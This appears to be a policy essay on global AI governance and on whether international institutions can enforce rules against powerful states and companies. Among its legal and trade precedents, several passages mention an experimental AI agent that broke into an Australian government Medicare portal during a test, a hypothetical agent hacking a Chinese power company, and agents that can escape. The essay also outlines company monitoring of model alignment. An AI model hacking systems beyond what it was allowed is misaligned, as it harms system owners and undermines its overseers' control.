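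Roberts and colleagues went further and recommended the patchwork. They identified two kinds of obstacle to a new agency. States see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, so they don't trust each other to keep an agreement. The institutions that might build that trust have overlapping mandates and more members than they were designed for, among other problems.

They also thought the nuclear comparison was misleading. The IAEA opened in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when governments agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, but AI has no equally scarce material, and it is used in almost every industry. An agency responsible for all of AI would need unprecedented powers, and its mandate might be outdated before it used them.

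This argument is stronger against an agency for all of AI than against one for frontier models, because training those models requires large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The politics have also changed somewhat since 2024, when Roberts and colleagues said there was no consensus on existential risk from AI. There is still no consensus, but 32 states now support the Call for Control.

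Roberts and colleagues took their main evidence from climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding deal in 2009, governments relied less on one central bargain and encouraged cities, regions and companies to act as well. Roberts and colleagues admitted that participants in such a system can shirk or break their promises, but cited research finding that the boldest climate pledges had been the most credible. The comparison is only moderately encouraging, because global carbon dioxide emissions are higher now than in 2009. Climate policy also still centres on the Paris Agreement, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and AI has no such treaty.

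For AI, they recommended coordinating the existing bodies around goals developed by experts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, could supply standard measurements and policy advice. Many states regard the OECD as a European club, so the G20, which includes both the United States and China, could give it the task, as it has done with parts of international tax policy. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to work towards a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

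### The US–China channel

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council meeting. The US government then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement as narrow. It has two members, and the measures announced at the time did not include inspections or penalties.

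Even so, it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the Chinese government might take it for an attack by the US military. A quick message could correct that misunderstanding. The hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 had a similar purpose.

A channel between governments works only if the other side answers and the government sending the message knows what happened. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the Medicare case, even the developer did not know what had happened for weeks.

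### The White House accord

Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Brockman, who had once proposed an international agency, signed for OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

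The one-page accord has four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, and includes making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. On paper, the accord therefore clearly applies to an experimental agent like the one in the Medicare case, but it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does.

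But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes telling a foreign government that an agent has broken into its computers.

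### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and online on 9 November. ABC Color lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI security. ABC Color does not say who signed it, so the treasury secretary's attendance does not prove that the United States accepted the text. Macron wrote in a post that he had secured "commitments from everyone" (translated by NDTV, 2026).

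The Paris Call promises more transparency than the accord does. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the results, except for sensitive ones, in a shared public repository. They also promised faster warnings of serious incidents and said they would study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers committed to letting qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to having a way to shut the models down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Other countries and companies can still join. ABC Color mentions no penalty for a signatory that does nothing.

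### China's organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that 29 countries signed up, most of them low- and middle-income. That figure comes from a small news site and counts signatures, so some of the 29 may not have ratified and become full members.

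The organisation emphasises development and technology transfer more than safety. Mills describes no duties for developers and no sanctions. The organisation's appeal is understandable, because a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives it examined.

At the Security Council, China's ambassador had condemned countries for forming "a petty us-versus-them clique" in technology and invited everyone to join China's own initiative, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The new organisation and Pax Silica look rather like the competing forums that Klein and Patrick feared. A government unhappy with one group's safety standards could go to the other for chips or models.

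### Promises under competition

Critics of these arrangements expect companies and governments to abandon voluntary promises when keeping them means falling behind. In May 2026, for example, concern about competition delayed even an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing because he disliked the text, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China. He later signed a version without a ceremony.

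Developers face the same pressure. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on significant new models, but it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing one. Google called that release experimental and the delay was short, but the promise would have taken very little effort to keep.

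Governments are no more reliable. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice by early 2023, according to Roberts and colleagues, and the rest suffered no consequences.

Defenders can reply that a pledge often becomes the basis for a law. The accord itself leaves open that its measures could become regulation. If a company has already paid for an outside evaluator, it has less reason to fight a law that makes its competitors hire one too. The accord would then be a useful start, but Congress would still have to make its measures binding.

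### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement among a few states, whether voluntary or binding, can leave everyone else with risks they never accepted. Guterres said in New Delhi, the day before Kratsios spoke there, that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticises Kratsios for not explaining how sovereignty would protect even the United States from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI or from a self-spreading cyberattack.

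Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Australia plans to do so, but its regulator's powers will not extend beyond its borders. The argument from sovereignty also supports Australia, because the American agent entered a server that belonged to the Australian government.

The US government could answer that Australia should have secured the portal, and that American help with cyber defence would do more for Australia than a treaty. This argument has some merit, because a patched server would have kept the agent out. But securing systems this well is harder for low-income countries, which have hardly any incident response teams.

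In the Paris Call, policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Of the commitments made that autumn, this was the most relevant to victims abroad. The intrusion into the Medicare portal would probably have been too small to count as large-scale harm.

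## Can an institution enforce its rules against a powerful state?

Some scholars of international law think states seldom break their promises on purpose, so they would not worry much about the lack of penalties in agreements like these. Others think states keep the promises that are easy to keep, and would expect the United States or China to break a difficult one unless breaking it would hurt them more than keeping it.

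### Why states break rules

Abram and Antonia Chayes made the more hopeful argument in *On Compliance* (1993). Governments don't have to sign treaties, so they mostly sign ones that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine. When a state does break a rule, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or trained staff, or the years it takes to change an industry. Sanctions do little to fix these problems and are expensive for the countries that impose them. Chayes and Chayes preferred regular reports, ways to settle disputes over what a rule means, and practical help.

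Even a superpower has corrected a treaty violation without a court ruling or a fine. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. US officials complained for years and said they would not sign a new arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and his government dismantled the radar. Patient diplomacy helped, but the United States was also withholding a treaty that the Soviet Union wanted.

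George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the hopeful view of treaty compliance in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In a deeper treaty, a state gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the penalty has to be larger. If a country's developers would gain $10 billion from skipping a safety test and had a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $40 billion for the expected loss to equal the gain. High compliance may therefore show only that governments sign treaties that require very little change.

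Some countries might break an AI treaty because they lack the means to comply, and others because they choose not to. If Barbados failed to test frontier models as a treaty required, it would probably be because it had nobody to do the testing. The United States and China have the experts and the money, so a failure by either would probably be deliberate, and training courses for regulators would not change it.

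### What treaties have achieved

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

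In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. They also compared features that negotiators can choose when drafting a treaty, and only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve treaties in other fields, including security and the environment. This is one of their main points for policymakers.

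That supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but the study also partly supports the other side. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. A threat of enforcement might contribute to that change without anyone having to carry it out.

The study is weaker evidence about enforcement than it first appears because governments choose which treaties to join and which ones to give penalties. They may accept strong penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, as exporters who want open markets do, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. If negotiators instead add penalties where they expect cheating, the study could understate their effect. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that the UN's children's rights convention had probably increased child labour, but a government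 that joins may also start counting working children more carefully, which would raise the recorded number.

An average across many countries is also weak evidence about the two that matter most for governing advanced AI, because a penalty that works on 150 governments could still fail against the United States.

### Obedience to the International Court of Justice

Studies of the International Court of Justice are more encouraging. Constanze Schulte reviewed the Court's whole record in *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) and found that states had generally carried out its final judgments, though sometimes late. They had complied much less well with provisional measures, the orders the Court makes while a case is still running. Colter Paulson (2004) examined final judgments since 1987 and found little open defiance. In *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent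 Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007), Aloysius Llamzon concluded that states had complied substantially, though imperfectly, with nearly all of the recent decisions.

Some of the states that lost their cases were stronger than the states that won. Libya withdrew from a disputed strip of desert within four months of losing its case against Chad in 1994. Nigeria handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2008, six years after the judgment and after much UN mediation.

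But the Court can hear a dispute only if the governments involved consent, so these studies cover a favourable sample. Libya and Chad had agreed to send it their border dispute, which suggests that both wanted it settled. A government that expects to defy a judgment can withhold its consent, and the dispute is then never counted. Because the studies cover only disputes that governments were willing to lose, they are not much use for predicting what would happen if a treaty forced the United States into court over a frontier model.

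The samples are also small, and the researchers had to decide what counts as compliance. In 2004 the Court ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom US authorities had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to give that order, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008. A president who wanted to obey an international judgment on AI might have the same difficulty, since the United States has almost no federal law on frontier models to apply.

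### When the loser has a veto

Abram Chayes, one of Nicaragua's lawyers in its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, believed that states generally comply with their international obligations. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, after the Court decided that it had jurisdiction. In June 1986 the judges told the United States to stop supporting the rebels and to pay compensation, but Congress approved $100 million for the rebels that year.

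The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and on 31 July 11 members voted for the draft resolution and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The United States vetoed another in October. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for full compliance, but its resolution had no legal force. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid and good relations with the United States, dropped the claim for compensation.

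In 2016 an arbitration tribunal under the UN's law of the sea convention ruled for the Philippines and found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China had ratified the convention, which provides for compulsory arbitration, but it boycotted the case and rejected the award. The ruling did not make China leave the disputed waters, and Chinese ships have continued to block Filipino fishing boats there. It did strengthen the Philippines' diplomatic position, and several navies cite it when they sail in the South China Sea.

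The UN Security Council has enforced rules against weaker states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors then confirmed violations, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, and nobody could penalise it for leaving. Iran kept to the limits at first, then complied less and less as American pressure grew.

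An AI treaty could borrow one device from the Iran nuclear deal. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the terms, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. The sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China, which refused to recognise them.

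If an AI treaty had a snapback clause, a permanent member of the Security Council that broke the rules would have to win a vote to escape the penalty, and any other permanent member could veto that. However, the United States and China would have to accept in advance a clause that could be used against them, whereas the one they accepted in 2015 covered penalties on Iran.

Two powerful states can also enforce an agreement by each threatening to stop complying if the other does. This takes little effort, but it leaves them with no other means of enforcement when relations collapse. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, and suspended the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The US government responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they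 would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other's compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A conflict over Taiwan could end an inspection deal between the United States and China in the same way.

### Sanctions on the judges

The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. Members have often failed to arrest wanted leaders. Omar al-Bashir visited Chad, South Africa and Jordan as Sudan's president while the Court wanted him on charges of genocide and other crimes in Darfur. Mongolia, which buys most of its fuel from Russia, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024, about 18 months after the Court issued a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The Court found that Mongolia had broken its obligations, but the finding carried no fine.

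The Court's warrants still restrict where people can go. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in Johannesburg, where South Africa would have had a legal duty to arrest him. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and flew him to The Hague, but by then he no longer held power and had fallen out with his successor.

The United States refused to cooperate, and in 2020 President Trump also sanctioned the Court's prosecutor over an investigation of crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged abuses by Americans. President Biden lifted the sanctions the next year. Trump issued a new order in February 2025, mainly because of the Court's warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and by the end of that year his government had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

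These sanctions forbid Americans to do business with the people listed, but they also have effects well beyond the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble paying by card even in Europe. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the Court. The Court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

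The pressure has not made the Court withdraw the Netanyahu warrant. But a tribunal for AI would be even more vulnerable to such pressure, because it might have to judge the companies that run its computers. From the day it opened, it would need banks and suppliers outside American control, and member governments willing to protect them.

### Retaliation in trade

The WTO has made the United States withdraw tariffs. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. After the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. Its list included citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the next election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December, saying they had achieved their purpose.

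Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies and got permission to retaliate, partly by suspending protection for American patents and copyrights. In 2010 the US government agreed to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147.3 million a year while the dispute continued. The US did not fully comply, since the payments let it keep subsidising its own farmers, but Brazil received compensation.

Antigua and Barbuda also won the right to suspend protection of American intellectual property, but a decade later it had not used it. Much of its income comes from tourism, many of its visitors are American, and the US government warned in 2013 that retaliation would hurt Antigua's own interests. The authorised amount was also too small to have influenced Congress. Brazil had much the same legal right, but it had a large market and could withstand a dispute with the United States.

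The United States eventually disabled the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, so one country can block any appointment. The Obama administration opposed one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every new appointment, complaining that the judges invented obligations and missed deadlines. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. When WTO panels ruled against Trump's steel tariffs in 2022, the Biden administration appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, so the rulings never took effect.

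In 2020, the EU, China, Canada and other members partly repaired the damage by setting up a substitute that hears appeals between them, but the United States has not joined. An AI treaty could avoid the original mistake by letting a majority appoint the judges, or by keeping judges in office until their replacements arrive.

### The charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold permits for the carbon emissions of every flight that landed in or took off from the EU. The permits had to cover the whole journey, including fuel burned over Nevada on a flight from San Francisco to London. An airline that handed over too few permits could face a fine of €100 for each missing tonne and, eventually, a ban from EU airports.

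American airlines challenged the EU's aviation emissions law at the Court of Justice and lost in December 2011. The judges reasoned that the airlines had chosen to fly to Europe and could therefore be asked to meet European conditions. The AI Act's reach over foreign developers rests on essentially the same reasoning.

The EU won in court and then retreated. China told its airlines not to take part without government approval, and Airbus said China was holding up orders worth billions of dollars. India and Russia joined the protests. The US Congress passed a law letting the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend enforcement for flights to and from other continents. The official reason was to give the International Civil Aviation Organization time to agree on a global scheme.

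That agency adopted a scheme in 2016, so European pressure had some effect. But the scheme mainly requires airlines to offset growth in their emissions above a baseline, and many countries could stay out of it in its early years. The EU repeatedly extended the exemption for long-haul flights but kept its charge on flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines.

### The fine on Google

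On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers on its Play store. It gave the company 60 days to change both practices or face further penalties, according to The Journal's *European Union risks US fury after hitting Google with fines*. The two fines totalled 0.22% of Google's turnover, although the law allows up to 10%.

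Trump answered the next day. He promised an investigation under Section 301, part of a 1974 trade law that lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose practices he finds unfair. He also said the penalties would "be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He had made a similar threat after a larger fine on Google the previous September (Fortnam, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*, 2025). In June ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) was still setting out what such a case might contain.

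Four months after the new threat, the case had apparently still not begun. On 28 November the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged Trump to open it. Three days earlier the US government had proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, but on the ground that European governments encourage too much manufacturing. The rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 US-EU trade deal (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*). The proposal also includes an alternative rate of 20% in case the EU's commitments prove unsatisfactory (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*), so the United States could increase the pressure later.

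To comply, Google had begun to change its search results by October and had introduced some of the new developer fees it had announced, according to SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*. The 60 days had run out in September, and the Commission was still deciding whether the changes were enough. Google said the rules had forced it to remove live hotel and flight prices from search, and Daily Sabah's *New row with US in sight as EU slaps Google* reported that it might challenge the fines in court.

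The EU has therefore held out so far, and a giant American company has changed its products because of a European order that the US government opposed. This is the best recent evidence for the EU model. But the fines were small for Google, and The Journal mentions accusations that the Commission delayed them to protect relations with the United States. Threats that fail to reverse one decision may still delay or soften the next.

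The harder part of the dispute concerns AI. In July the Commission also ordered Google to open features of its Android phone system to rival AI assistants and to share search data with competitors. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called this "de facto forced technology transfer" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Google has asked the EU's General Court to suspend and annul both orders, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The US Justice Department has also applied to support X, Elon Musk's social network, in its challenge to a €120 million EU fine, as Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reported. The Commission should prefer these court challenges to a tariff, since they are a fairly respectful form of resistance.

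### Pressure that could work on AI

In the successful cases, the enforcer did not need the United States to agree at the time. The EU could impose tariffs on American oranges, and the Commission could fine a company that earns money in Europe and provides its services there through an Irish subsidiary, as the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records. Nicaragua and Antigua had favorable judgments but nothing of comparable value to withhold.

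A country can withhold supplies that others need, as well as access to a large market. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but within three weeks the two governments had agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to more Chinese companies.

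AI has similar bottlenecks. A Dutch company, ASML, alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. In theory, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could block supplies to a country that broke an AI treaty. Both governments rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be much more likely to use that power against China than against the United States.

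The airline case shows that market pressure may stop working when a rule governs conduct abroad. The order against Google concerned services it offers to Europeans, but the airline charge applied to fuel burned over other countries, whose governments took it as an attempt to legislate for them. Many of the AI rules that matter most also govern conduct abroad, such as how a developer trains a model in Texas or which experimental agents it connects to the internet. Congress could forbid American developers to give the Commission access to an unreleased model, as it prepared to forbid airlines to take part in the permit scheme.

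China and the United States opposed the airline charge together in 2012, but in AI each would like to see the other's developers restrained. This gives the EU an advantage it did not have then, though the Commission could lose it by ordering both countries' companies to stop a similar kind of training at the same time.

No AI regulator has yet had to enforce a demanding order over a powerful state's objections. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the European Commission's questions, but this requires little of them, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that compliance with undemanding rules is weak evidence of enforcement. A better test would be an order that costs a leading developer several months of sales, or that opens an unreleased model to inspection, after which the American government threatens tariffs or tells the developer not to comply. If the order was still in force a year later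 and the developer had obeyed it, this would show that control over market access can be used to enforce rules against a powerful state. If the Commission suspended the order, or the developer left Europe and carried on elsewhere, a global regime could not rely on market access to enforce its most important rules. Showing that the method works against both the United States and China would require the same test of a Chinese developer, with the Chinese government objecting.

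## Can international rules bind companies and AI systems directly?

The European Commission can give orders to a developer because EU law applies to companies as well as states. Most international law doesn't apply to companies directly, so governments have to apply its rules to them.

### The usual route

The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials reaches companies through national law, as treaties normally do. It requires each member state to make companies liable for such bribes and leaves the investigations to national authorities. The penalties can be large. In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay US and German authorities about $1.6 billion to settle bribery cases.

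However, this approach depends on national governments passing and enforcing the necessary laws. Britain ratified the convention in 1998 but had no adequate bribery law until 2011. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the American foreign bribery law for 180 days, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The United States was still a party to the convention, but its companies had less reason to fear prosecution. An AI treaty would have the same weakness, since the government responsible for restraining a developer might also want that developer to beat its foreign rivals.

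Four existing systems come closer to binding companies directly: UN sanctions lists, EU data protection law, international criminal law and the rules for deep-seabed mining.

### UN sanctions lists

The UN Security Council can target a single company with binding sanctions, as Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) note in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*.

To add a company to the sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, a government proposes the name to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members and gives its reasons. If no member objects within a fixed period, usually ten working days, the committee adds the name. Every state must then freeze the company's assets without delay and stop people in its territory from sending it money. Governments do this through their own laws, but banks in most countries routinely check customers against the list, so a company can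 quickly lose its accounts around the world.

Any committee member can block a name, so the United States could keep an American developer off a similar list for AI. The method would be more useful against a company that no Council member wanted to protect, such as a small firm selling a model that helps people make pathogens. But the firm might reappear under another name. The Council's North Korea committee listed a shipping company, Ocean Maritime Management, in 2014, after Panama found weapons hidden under sugar on one of the company's ships. The next year, UN investigators reported that most of the company's ships had new names. An AI developer could evade a listing more easily than a shipping company, because it could move its model's weights to a new firm.

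The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research group, measured how often UN sanctions achieve their purpose. Sanctions meant to coerce a target into changing its behaviour succeeded 10% of the time, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* Those meant to constrain a target, for instance by cutting off its money, or to signal that it had broken an international norm, succeeded 27% of the time.

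These percentages rest on few cases. The consortium's database at one stage held 56 episodes, according to *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*. Eckert testified to the US Senate that 59% of episodes concerned armed conflict. A company that needs customers and a bank should be easier to coerce than rebels fighting for survival. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's other findings support this. Sanctions on countries succeeded almost half the time when the target's trade with the sanctioning countries exceeded 10% of its economic output, compared with a third of the time overall. Narrow demands worked better than vague ones, and threats better than the sanctions themselves. A threat to list a developer unless it handed over specific logs would fit these conditions well, if the Council could agree to make it.

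### The Kadi judgment

A sanctions committee can also make mistakes. In October 2001 it listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. The next month the committee listed Al Barakaat, a money transfer network through which many Somalis supported their families. The staff of the US commission on the September 11 attacks later reported that investigators could not substantiate the network's alleged links to terrorism.

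Kadi and the Swedish branch of Al Barakaat challenged the freezes in the EU courts. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that it could review the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution, but not the resolution itself. It annulled the regulation as it applied to them because the EU had violated their rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and, in the circumstances, to property. The EU relisted Kadi after sending him a short summary of reasons, and he won again. The UN removed him from its list in 2012.

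Partly because of the Kadi litigation, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the Council decides to keep it. Most other UN sanctions lists still have no such reviewer.

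An AI list would need one from the start. A developer could afford excellent lawyers, and the case against it might rely on secret intelligence or logs that only the developer could interpret. If the EU courts annulled the freeze, the developer could keep its European bank accounts even though the Security Council still required every state to close them.

### Data protection and the home regulator

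The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies since May 2018, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU. National authorities enforce it. If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its European headquarters normally acts as lead authority and handles cases for all of them. For Meta, Google, TikTok and OpenAI, the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

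The lead authority investigates and sends its draft decision to the others. If any object and the authorities cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by vote. This spares companies 27 separate investigations, but it gives much influence to one small country whose tax revenue depends heavily on American companies.

Enforcement of the GDPR has been slow. On the day it took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb helped users file complaints that Facebook and Instagram had no valid legal basis for personalised advertising. Ireland's data protection regulator announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. It had proposed fining Facebook €28 million to €36 million, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it on the main legal question, and the final fine was €210 million. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2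 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only because the board required it to. Companies usually appeal, and the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. It has reportedly collected less than 1% of the more than €4 billion in fines it has imposed.

The EU adopted common rules for handling cross-border GDPR complaints on 26 November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the trouble with the old procedure to differences between countries. Investigations should now normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 extra months for the most complex cases. The rules will apply only to cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*), so nobody will know for some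 time whether they work.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem because the Commission itself supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but a global regime could not avoid it so easily. If each developer's home country took the lead, the United States would handle most of the important cases. The other members would need the power to outvote it, as Europe's authorities outvoted Ireland, and it is hard to imagine the US government accepting that.

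Data protection law is also hard to enforce against companies that have no office or assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable and has apparently paid none of the fines. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

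### Corporate crime

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. France proposed extending this to companies when governments negotiated the treaty in 1998. Many countries had no criminal liability for companies, and they feared that the Court would take over any case against a company because their own courts could not prosecute it. The negotiators ran out of time to solve this, and France withdrew the proposal.

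The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 goes further and would give a planned African court power to try companies for 14 crimes, including corruption, terrorism and trafficking in hazardous waste. The prosecutor could prove a company's knowledge even if the relevant information was divided among its employees. That rule would fit cases against AI developers well, because one team may know that an agent can escape while another decides to connect it to the internet. But hacking is not among the 14 crimes, and the protocol still has far fewer than the 15 ratifications it needs.

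One international tribunal has tried companies. In 2012 the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed aired reports on people it said were confidential witnesses at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. The tribunal charged the company and an editor, Karma Khayat, with contempt. Its rules allowed it to punish any "person" for contempt, and in 2014 its appeal judges held that this could include a company. The tribunal eventually acquitted both defendants. In 2016 it convicted a newspaper company, Akhbar Beirut, in a similar case and fined it €6,000. These cases show that an international court can try a company, but only for interfering with the court's own work.

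National courts have gone much further than international courts in holding companies criminally responsible. In 2022 the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in New York to supporting Islamic State and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had paid the group so that it could keep a factory in Syria running. An AI treaty could require every member to make certain acts by developers a crime and to prosecute or extradite the executives responsible. Such a treaty would still work through national law, as treaties usually do, but it would spread the power to prosecute among many governments.

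### Contracts for the seabed

The regime for deep-sea mining comes closest to binding companies directly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority manages them for its members. A company that wants to explore must find a member state to sponsor it, then sign a contract with the Authority. The sponsor must supervise the company, and the Authority can suspend or end the contract for serious and persistent breaches.

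A contractor can also sue the Authority, or be sued by it, before the Seabed Disputes Chamber in Hamburg. The Chamber is one of the few international courts whose decisions are enforceable in every member state in the same way as judgments of that state's highest court.

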